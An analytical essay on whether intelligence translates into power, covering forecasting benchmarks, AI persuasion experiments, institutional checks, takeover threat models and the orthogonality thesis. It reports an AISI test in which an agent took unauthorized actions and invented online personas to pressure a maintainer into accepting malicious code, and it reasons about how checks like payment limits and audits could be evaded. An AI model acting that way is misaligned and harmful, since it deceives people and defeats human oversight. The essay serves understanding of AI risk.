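Ball imagines a planet with mountains but no water, which is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He supposes we give a superintelligent AI a map of it and ask exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no calculation could produce the answer before the 50 years are up, so we would have to wait. He uses the example to illustrate what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, which means that the process has no shortcut.

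But a computer can be faster than nature even without a shortcut. Weather services, for example, calculate tomorrow's weather step by step and finish today. Ball's conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that the planet is so complicated that no computer could go through the steps faster than the planet does. That is plausible if the AI has to place every stream.

The example depends heavily on the word "exactly", and Ball explicitly rules out a roughly right answer. Water runs downhill, so a geographer with a good map could mark the likely seas and the largest valleys in an afternoon. Someone buying land for a port would need little more than this rough map.

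A reader commenting on Ball's essay makes a similar objection, that placing every lake is much harder than anything an AI would have to do to take over the world. The reader points out that the takeover in the *AI 2027* scenario uses fairly ordinary politics, biological weapons and a lot of factory building, none of which requires extraordinary foresight. People already run an economy and build the machines that make advanced chips without such foresight. The reader therefore wants Ball to name the tasks he thinks AI systems will never manage.

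### Steering instead of predicting

Controlling a system makes it easier to predict. Someone who digs a river's channel knows where the water will run, and someone who can keep intervening in a system only needs to predict its behavior up to the next correction.

Suppose you balance a broom upright on your palm, and its lean doubles every half second. If it starts at a tenth of a degree and you do nothing, it will lean 45 degrees in less than four and a half seconds. Forecasting its lean far ahead would require an extremely accurate measurement of its starting position. But if you adjust your hand every half second, the lean only grows from 0.1 to 0.2 degrees between adjustments, and the broom stays up. Engineers design some fighter aircraft to be unstable because instability helps the aircraft turn quickly. A computer keeps them level by adjusting the control surfaces many times a second.

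Chaos is weaker protection than it first seems against a system that reacts quickly, because the system can make small corrections as events unfold, much as you keep a broom upright on your palm by moving your hand. But it can do this only if it controls something. A system that already manages trading or deliveries has many chances to make such corrections.

Steering also requires knowing which way a push will move things, which is obvious with a broom but much less so with a crowd or a government. Steering works best when mistakes have minor consequences, and a failed attempt to take power may have serious ones.

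### The Emperor of China's nose

The best example of a missing fact is the length of the Emperor of China's nose, an example Yarvin borrows from the physicist Richard Feynman. A doctor who measured the nose with calipers would know its length more accurately than an AI that studied DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, however clever the AI was.

Suppose men's noses average 5.5 cm and typically differ from the average by 0.4 cm. Someone who knows nothing else about the emperor should guess 5.5 cm and will typically be wrong by 0.4 cm. If the portraits explain half of the variance (the square of the typical difference), the best possible guess from them is typically wrong by about 0.28 cm. A good statistician can achieve that accuracy, and an infinite intelligence with the same portraits can't improve on it. The doctor, using calipers, might be within 0.05 cm.

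But the 0.28 cm is irreducible only until someone gets more information. The main obstacle to getting it is access to the emperor, since calipers are cheap. An AI system that could read the doctor's notes or pay the doctor would learn the answer without being especially intelligent. Yarvin is right that thinking can't replace looking, but his example shows the limits of a mind in a sealed room much better than those of a system that can send messages and spend money.

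Many facts are also missing only because they are tedious to collect. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system answered questions in forecasting competitions by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The system can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week.

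The forecaster still thinks language models have worse judgement than people, because the models have no life experience and don't have a feel for how things usually go. But this now seems less important to the forecaster, since people often rely on judgement when a proper analysis would take too long.

### A genius raised by Aristotle

Ball imagines a baby with an enormous IQ who grows up in ancient Greece with Aristotle as a teacher. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe don't follow from first principles. He contrasts his view with that of Yudkowsky, who by Ball's account believes that a superintelligence could infer gravity, and even relativity, from a few still frames of a falling apple.

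Suppose the apple starts at rest, the frames are a tenth of a second apart, and the viewer knows the scale. In the first three frames, the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 cm. It falls 4.9 cm in the first interval and 14.7 cm in the second, and the 9.8 cm difference gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. A fourth frame, at 44.1 cm, would fit a constant acceleration, so four frames are enough to infer a simple law of falling.

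Frames of a falling apple aren't enough to establish Newton's theory, which says that the force pulling the apple down also keeps the Moon in orbit, because the Moon isn't in them. Relativity is harder still to establish. At the apple's speed of about two metres per second, the effects that depend on speed are too small for a camera to show, at less than one part in ten million billion. A powerful reasoner might well think of relativity as one of many theories that the frames don't rule out, but it would need other evidence to find out whether relativity was true.

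Aristotle's pupil might do better than Ball suggests in some subjects, though. Mathematics requires hardly any new facts, and a reader replying to Yarvin points out that humanity went thousands of years without inventing the logarithm. Galileo studied falling bodies by rolling balls down a slope and timing them with a water clock, and the Greeks had water clocks too. Discovering bacteria would be much harder, because somebody would first have to make good lenses.

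How much a genius can discover therefore depends on which facts they can obtain. An AI system today starts with most of what people have written since Aristotle, and it may be able to order laboratory equipment, so the pupil is a poor guide to how much such a system could discover.

Ball's argument is stronger when it concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. People usually get such knowledge by trying things, in experiments or new companies, which takes time and money. He therefore supports automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once. In his view, AI will produce more good predictions, but these are of little use until someone can check them. Such laboratories would make new facts easier to get for any AI system that can use them, including a misaligned one.

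### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Ball also denies that all the world's knowledge is on the internet. His example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Some of its knowledge is secret, and Taiwanese law forbids making it public. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words. It is spread across the company, so no employee knows all of it. The mirror-makers at Zeiss have similar knowledge.

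Ball traces this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Each of them knows things about their own work and surroundings that never reach the planner.

A misaligned system might ignore Taiwanese law and steal some of this knowledge. Cameras and sensors could also record what skilled workers do, as the Zeiss example suggested. But a recording may leave out what a worker feels or smells, and anyone who tried to copy a chip factory from recordings would probably ruin many batches before one worked.

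However, Hayek's argument also explains how people benefit from knowledge they don't have. Someone deciding whether to buy a phone needs to know its price, not how to make its chips. An AI system with money could buy chips in the same way. Tacit knowledge is therefore not much of an obstacle to a system that gains wealth and influence by trading with people.

It is a much bigger obstacle to a system that wants to do without people. The reader who criticizes Ball's dry planet agrees with him here. A takeover seems unlikely to this reader as long as AI systems can't do all the work an economy needs, because they couldn't keep themselves running afterwards. This protects people against a system that would get rid of them, but less against one that would rule them, because that system could rely on people for work such as farming.

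### A prediction that could turn out wrong

So far these arguments have mostly been about what is possible in principle. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction that people can test. In April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident about teams of people with simple automated tools. (They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

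"AI as Normal Technology" argues that machines beat people at chess because people are slow, and that speed matters little in most other tasks. It also suggests that chance affects political events so much that trained people already forecast them with close to the lowest error possible. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

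The usual way to score a forecast shows what it would mean to be close to the limit. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information really makes the chance of an event *p*, and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is:

average score = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

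The last term is the irreducible error, which is the average score of a perfect forecaster. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. A forecaster who said 60% would average 0.22, which looks nearly as good. But suppose a betting market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. The contract is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows the right probability makes an average profit of 17%. A forecaster whose score is close to the limit can still lose a lot of money to someone slightly better.

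Nobody can observe *p* directly. A tournament can't show how much of the winner's error is irreducible, only whether another forecaster does better.

Some people are clearly better at forecasting than others. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters. They could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the limit, and the prediction depends on whether the best forecasters are too.

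### How AI has done in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run most of the direct comparisons. In its matches between AI systems and professional forecasters, a score of zero means the two teams did equally well. The professionals were 20.03 points ahead in the second quarter of 2025. In the next match, from January to April 2026, they were only 1.25 points ahead over 99 questions, and Metaculus could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team did better, it was often by a larger margin.

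Those figures are for teams. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the same questions, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

AI forecasting improved faster than Metaculus expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test.

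The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition open to both people and machines. An AI system came third in the spring. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. An AI system won it on 5 September 2026, and others took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone in Texas. He told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

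These results are impressive, but each has weaknesses as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best in the world. Its questions resolve within about four months and cover subjects such as the oil price and a disease outbreak as well as politics. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison has a different problem. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems get their accuracy by copying betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation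 of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it benefits if they stay ahead. But the complaint about teams is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

It also describes a Financial Times test on US central bank decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. Before the bank cut interest rates in September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of the cut, the market put its probability in the low 90s, and the AI system's estimate had fallen below 90%. However, the test used past decisions, with controls meant to keep the AI from knowing the results.

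The tournament results don't refute the prediction yet, because AI systems have caught up with very good forecasters but haven't clearly beaten current teams of the best people on political questions. The results don't confirm the reasoning behind the prediction either, because AI would reach the human level whether it was about to stop there or keep improving. Alexander expects the next two years to show which is happening.

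### How much room is left above the best people?

In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will end up far ahead of the best human forecasters. He begins with the best evidence against this view, a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves. It found that betting markets predicted American football games only about 3% more accurately than a simple statistical model, and film revenues about 6% more accurately. Since so much extra effort improved accuracy so little, there may not have been much room left to improve.

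Alexander replies that sport is an unusually hard case. Leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. Politics has many easier questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on that by 0.13, removing about half of the error, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study. The professionals' remaining error is a mixture of chance and human mistakes, in unknown proportions.

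Alexander then makes three rough guesses about how well the best possible AI would forecast, based on how much earlier advances helped in forecasting and chess. If a market gave a 50% chance to events that later happened, the best possible AI would give them 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the guess. He calls his conversions napkin maths, so these figures are only rough.

Even the lowest figure would be a bigger advantage than it sounds. Suppose an AI could divide events that a market puts at 50% into two equal groups, with real chances of 36% and 64%. Its average forecast for the events that happened would be only 54% (0.64² + 0.36²), yet it could pay 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents, an expected profit of 28%. For its average forecast to reach 62%, the two groups would need real chances of about 25% and 75%.

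One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Profits like that don't last, because each purchase raises the price and other traders notice. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply the money by as much again, the developer said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and other people now had similar systems. Those people include forecasting companies such as Mantic, which has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

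To plan, a system that wanted power would also need to predict what would happen if it did one thing rather than another, a skill the tournaments barely test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

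The effect of a decision is hard to measure because nobody can go back and see what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, in which they can reload a saved game and change one decision. Forecasts over decades, whether by people or machines, are also largely untested.

### Are software flaws like the emperor's nose?

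Yarvin applies the same argument to servers that an attacker could take over with a single web request. He accepts that some must exist but says infinite intelligence "won't be infinitely better at finding them". If a program could find and take over such servers automatically, he asks, wouldn't somebody already be trying it?

The comparison with the emperor's nose is weak, and finding flaws in a published program is more like chess in two respects. First, the flaws are in the code for anyone to find. For years, everyone who read the code containing Log4Shell had the relevant facts, but nobody saw what they meant. Better reasoning can supply that understanding. Second, a researcher can test a suspected flaw on a private copy of the program within seconds.

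Programs also have a version of computational irreducibility. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop running, and later results extended this to most questions about what programs do. But an attacker doesn't need a method that works on every program, because one flaw in one widely used program may be enough.

Yarvin asked why nobody was already doing it. The answer depends on what people and their tools could do when he wrote, so it can't show what a more able system would find. "Infinitely better" is also much more than an attacker needs. If two teams study the same code and one finds a flaw a week before the other, that team has a week to exploit or repair it.

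His argument works better for facts that aren't in public code, such as a company's private software, the layout of its network or a password. An attacker can't get these through intelligence alone. The company's staff can already see most of them, so a defender with an equally good AI system would start with more facts than the attacker.

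## How intelligence turns into power over people and institutions

An attacker who can't work out a password can ask someone who knows it. A clever AI system could get much of what it lacks in the same way, because people already have the money, permissions and ability to do physical work that it would need. Its power therefore depends partly on how well it can get people to cooperate and how much institutions limit what any one person can give away.

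### Authority and trust

Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, and that games like Go and Diplomacy (a board game about alliances) have misled people about it because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. He can give orders to soldiers, which a much smarter person without his office couldn't do.

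Patel suspects that abstract reasoning is even less closely related to extreme power than height is. Swedish data on chief executives suggest otherwise, at least for business, because cognitive ability mattered more than height. But personality mattered more than both combined, which fits his broader point.

Politicians win authority by persuading voters, and advisers share in it by being useful to whoever holds office. An AI system could try either, and intelligence might help with both.

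### Do smarter nations gain more than smarter people?

Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Jones (2011) reports in *National IQ and National Productivity* that 15 additional IQ points go with about 15% higher wages within a country, while a 15-point difference in average IQ between countries goes with 150% higher productivity. In *Hive Mind*, Jones calls this the "paradox of IQ". He argues that this happens because most of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to other people.

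If both figures describe cause and effect, a country whose average IQ rises by 15 points becomes 2.5 times as productive, but people's own additional points account for only a factor of 1.15. The remaining factor of about 2.2 would come from having smarter compatriots. On these figures, if an average earner becomes slightly more intelligent, other people gain about £5.50 for every £1 the earner gains. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while a Britain full of people like him built an empire.

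Jones suggests four ways in which this could happen:

- **Saving.** More intelligent people tend to be more patient, so they save more and their country builds up more capital.
- **Cooperation.** In experiments, people with higher IQs cooperate more in games that they play repeatedly. Suppose two traders earn £3 each per deal if both are honest. One of them could cheat and earn £5 once, but would then earn only £1 a deal because the other no longer trusts him. Over ten deals, honesty earns £30 and cheating earns £14.
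- **Fragile products.** Some products fail if any step goes wrong. If a product takes 100 steps and workers get each one right 99% of the time, only 37% of the products work. At 99.9%, about 90% work.
- **Policy.** More intelligent voters seem more likely to support free markets and trade, which Jones thinks make countries richer.

The comparison between countries uses unreliable data. Jones takes his national averages from a database that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with two co-authors. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2023) objects that the compilers never explained how they chose their samples, and that the African samples they left out had higher scores than those they included. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, Rebecca Sear, a psychologist whose campaign against the database has led to two retractions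 so far, says it has "absolutely no scientific merit". Warne (2022) is more favourable and notes that the latest version corrects errors and drops poorly documented samples.

Wealth may also raise IQ. A blog review of Jones's *Hive Mind* (2016) cites the long-term rise in test scores as a hint of this, but adds that Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich. Jones describes evidence that lead, arsenic and poor nutrition, all common problems in poor countries, lower children's scores.

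Jones points out that immigrants to the United States from different Asian and Pacific countries differ in average wages by only 20–30%. So the society someone works in seems to matter more than the country they come from. But a society's laws, capital and history could explain this just as well as its citizens' intelligence, so the 150% figure is weak evidence. The more modest claim that inventors and good colleagues often benefit others more than themselves doesn't depend on that figure.

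### Can copies of an AI cooperate as a nation does?

Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and that this is a better model than a single AI outthinking everyone. A reader replying on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could form a cooperating group on their own. People with different abilities have to work together, so power goes to whoever is well placed to direct them. An AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and every copy would have both.

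If Jones is right about spillovers, intelligence could be worth more to a group of AI copies with the same goals than to any person. Trevithick's engine mostly enriched strangers. But when one copy finds a better method, the benefit could go to the other copies, so the group would keep the £5.50 as well as the £1.

This depends on the copies sharing goals. Copies that work for rival companies might compete with each other, and their operators might not let them communicate. There is a little evidence that copies can cooperate without anyone arranging it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which an AI agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. But those agents all had the same task, so they had no conflict of interest.

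An AI's goals would still matter in Patel's automated firms, too. A firm can outcompete its rivals partly by planning better, and winning customers fairly doesn't guarantee that it will use its profits in ways the public would want.

### Does a capable system have power?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "intelligence" as the key idea. A blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as dividing it into "capability and power" and expecting people and organizations to stay mostly in control. They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment. A system that can design an excellent factory is very capable, but it can't change much until somebody gives it money and a building site.

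In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system. The system therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), a Carnegie India podcast, Kapoor similarly argues that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for power in the real world.

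*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. It expects the resulting systems to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong. But the reply works only against limits that a more capable system can get around. If a bank requires a passport to open an account, greater intelligence helps an applicant who doesn't have one only if the applicant can forge it or talk the clerk out of asking.

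A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people can remove these limits themselves. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of Apple's chief executive. If an executive approves everything a system recommends, the system decides what the company does, even though the executive keeps formal authority. Capability alone doesn't give a system power, but people have good reasons to give power to a system that has shown it is capable.

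### What can anyone say to a system administrator?

Persuasion is the most direct way to turn intelligence into power over people. In Gray Mirror, Yarvin argues that persuasion can achieve far less than people who worry about AI suppose. He cites a rule from military theory that a commander's IQ should be no more than about 15 points above his subordinates'. An infinitely intelligent AI could avoid this problem by saying only things that people understand, but that would limit what it could say.

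Yarvin's system administrator ignores any message that seems weird or makes no sense. He also considers how a message reached him, so an email from his boss counts for more than a line of text in a log file. Yarvin concludes that the administrator's own mind limits what any sender can get him to do, however intelligent the sender is. Yarvin expects the objection that an AI would just hack the boss's account, and says that hacking powers like these come from graphic novels.

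Yarvin is right that there is a limit, but very harmful messages may still be possible within it. Ordinary fraudsters use sentences anybody could understand to get sensible people to transfer their savings. A chess program has to follow the same rules as its opponent, and it wins by choosing better moves. The important question is how much more persuasive the best possible message is than one a skilled person would write. Experiments can at least show whether current AI systems already write more persuasive messages than skilled people do.

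### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, is the largest direct comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person, and measured every effect against a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

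The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to try hard. One group was the top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could also win up to £1,000.

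| Persuaders | Average shift in listeners' agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved listeners by about 13 points on average. Among those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of people. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than AI. The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

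In the fourth experiment, listeners had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

### Why did AI win?

AI wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and take about as long to send them, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

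They suggest that AI wins by giving listeners more facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but 12 when they slowed it down. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. An earlier study with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), assigned instructions to AI systems at random and found the same link between claims and persuasion. These results don't prove that the claims themselves change minds, because listeners may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

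Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

These results give Yarvin some support. AI's advantage depended on sending long messages quickly, and it would lose most of it if it could leave only one line in a log file. The results also support a narrow version of the surplus claim, since AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater when it worked at human speed. But a real system doesn't have to work that slowly, and ten thousand copies could hold as many conversations in 14 minutes as a typical canvasser holds in a career. The systems in the study were also ordinary language models, so the results don't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

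When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation decision. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but they haven't tested this.

The listeners were also unusual, because the researchers paid them to give a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, when most people would close the chat window. The study doesn't cover speech, meetings or conversations between people who know each other, and the researchers didn't let the human persuaders paste in prepared text. It is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled strangers in text conversations about policy, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could talk a general into a coup.

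### Did this refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Three of the experiments measured opinions, not actions, and supporting a policy isn't necessarily against anyone's interests. The donation experiment is a better test because donors gave up money, but they could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity. The canvassers also worked alone and without software, while Narayanan and Kapoor particularly had in mind teams with simple tools. A fair test would need something like a team of experienced fraud investigators, playing the fraudsters, and an AI each trying to get the same people to make a costly mistake. Such a test would be hard to run ethically.

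The prediction still stands as worded, but the results weaken the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people's slowness matters as much as it does in chess in only a few tasks, yet it mattered a great deal in text conversations too. They could reply that a canvasser with an AI writing assistant would be just as fast, which the experiment didn't test.

### The maintainer who refused

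Something close to Yarvin's example happened in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press one of the maintainers who approve changes to the project, but the maintainer refused to accept the code.

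AISI found no resulting harm and warns against reading too much into the case. It had switched off some safety filters, and some of the instructions wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution. It also isn't certain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The account comes mostly from AISI, which declined Scientific American's interview requests but plans an outside review.

The refusal fits Yarvin's argument. The maintainer only had to be unwilling to approve suspicious code from strangers, which didn't require being more intelligent than the agent. But one refusal is weak evidence of how other maintainers would respond. AISI adds that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them.

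An agent that can't persuade one maintainer can try others, and how much this helps depends on whether people report it. Suppose each maintainer has a 1% chance of approving the code and a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and the first report ends the campaign. If the agent tries them one at a time and never runs out of maintainers, its chance of success before anyone reports it is:

chance of success = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10)

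If the agent contacts maintainers one at a time, its chance of getting an approval before a report stops it is at most about 9%, however many it tries. With only ten maintainers to try, its chance is about 6%. Doubling the agent's persuasiveness would raise the 9% to 17%, and so would halving how often people report it. But if the agent contacts 500 maintainers at the same moment, it has a 99% chance that at least one will approve before the reports can stop it. Acting faster and running more copies could therefore help such an agent much more than making a better argument.

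### Are institutions already superhuman minds?

An AI system seeking power would have to deal with institutions as well as individuals. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he urges people to think of it as a collective, self-regulating system instead of a machine that acts alone.

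Companies and states are superhuman in how much they can do and how long they last, but often not in the quality of their thinking. Nobody could build an airliner alone, and a state can carry out plans that take longer than a human life. But no institution thinks better than the best humans in almost every field. An institution can't prove a theorem that is too hard for all its mathematicians, and a committee can make a decision that every member thinks is stupid.

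If a superhuman mind is anything that accomplishes more than any one person, then corporations qualify, and people already live with many of them. Grace's point that people mostly keep corporations in check is reassuring only if an AI system would be similar to a corporation.

| | Companies and states | Many copies of one AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wait for meetings, signatures and votes | Can think and reply in seconds, but still wait for deliveries and experiments |
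| Memory | Files, laws and habits, some of which leave with the staff | Exact records that every copy can use, but little knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Unity of purpose | Employees have their own goals, and can refuse or leak | Copies may share one goal, unless their tasks or instructions divide them |
| Error correction | Rivals, courts, journalists and voters find mistakes, often slowly | Developers can correct every copy at once, but the copies may all have the same blind spot |

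The AI system has a clear advantage in speed. Unity of purpose would also make it more effective, but it would remove the protection that people get from employees who refuse orders or leak information.

Institutions may correct errors better than copies of one AI system because their members think differently. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time. If they miss it independently, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one system that always miss the same cases would miss it once in ten, no better than a single reviewer. A plan made by the copies is also more fragile, since they may all miss the same mistake.

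### Which checks work against someone more intelligent?

Some checks require no cleverness from the people who carry them out. A bank can require a second employee to approve any large payment, and that employee can refuse without winning an argument with the person who asks. A court can order a company to stop, and a spending limit applies to good and bad plans alike. The separation of powers works partly this way. A president who persuades one official still needs money from a legislature and may need permission from a judge.

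These rules work only if people follow them and nobody finds a way around them. A system that isn't allowed to make one large payment might make a thousand small ones, and whoever writes the rule has to anticipate that. A persuasive system may also not need to break a rule if it can convince people to change it.

Other checks depend much more on the checker's understanding. An auditor has to notice that accounts are false, and a maintainer has to recognize malicious code even when it looks like an ordinary repair. If the system being checked is much better at hiding problems than the auditor is at finding them, an audit may reassure people without making them safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. Their view is more plausible for a payment limit than for a review of a million lines of code.

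Auditors can reduce this dependence by getting evidence from other sources, such as asking the bank for a company's balance rather than judging how honest the company's explanation sounds. The persuasion experiments suggest that this matters with AI, because listeners were so bad at telling which of its claims were false. They also suggest limiting how much a system can write to the person who decides, since AI was no longer more persuasive than people when it had to keep to human length and speed. Nobody has yet tested whether this protects real auditors.

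Both kinds of check also need people who judge independently. If the ministry, the court and the auditor all take advice from the same AI system, a single fault in its goals could affect all three.

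## Whether a more capable system's goals matter more

A fault in a widely used AI system's goals would be less worrying if more capable systems tended to have better goals, and more worrying if capability made the same fault do more harm. If we assume for the sake of argument that capability brings at least some power, it matters whether capability also changes a system's goals, the damage a flawed goal does, and how readily and steadily the system acts on that goal.

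### Could a system be too intelligent to have bad goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a superintelligence could devote itself to something pointless. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an AI system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi forever.

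Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This skill works the same way whatever the goal is, much as a navigation app finds the quickest route to a bank whether the driver wants to open an account or rob the bank. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

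The main objection is moral convergence, the idea that a good enough reasoner would discover what is right and come to want it. Bostrom's first answer comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. For example, a skilled fraudster may know how much his victims will suffer and defraud them anyway.

However, the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a strong enough desire could override them, or a system might plan very well without forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging to have all his dental appointments on Tuesdays.

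Even if more capable systems converged on the correct moral views, that might not be much comfort. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) mentions the possibility that ending the human species is the most ethical thing to do. If that were true, a system that discovered it and acted on it would be doing the right thing, but most people would still want to stop it.

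The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair, because developers don't choose goals at random. Most ways of putting car parts together don't make a working car, but most cars leave the factory working. The thesis shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show how often developers will succeed in producing them.

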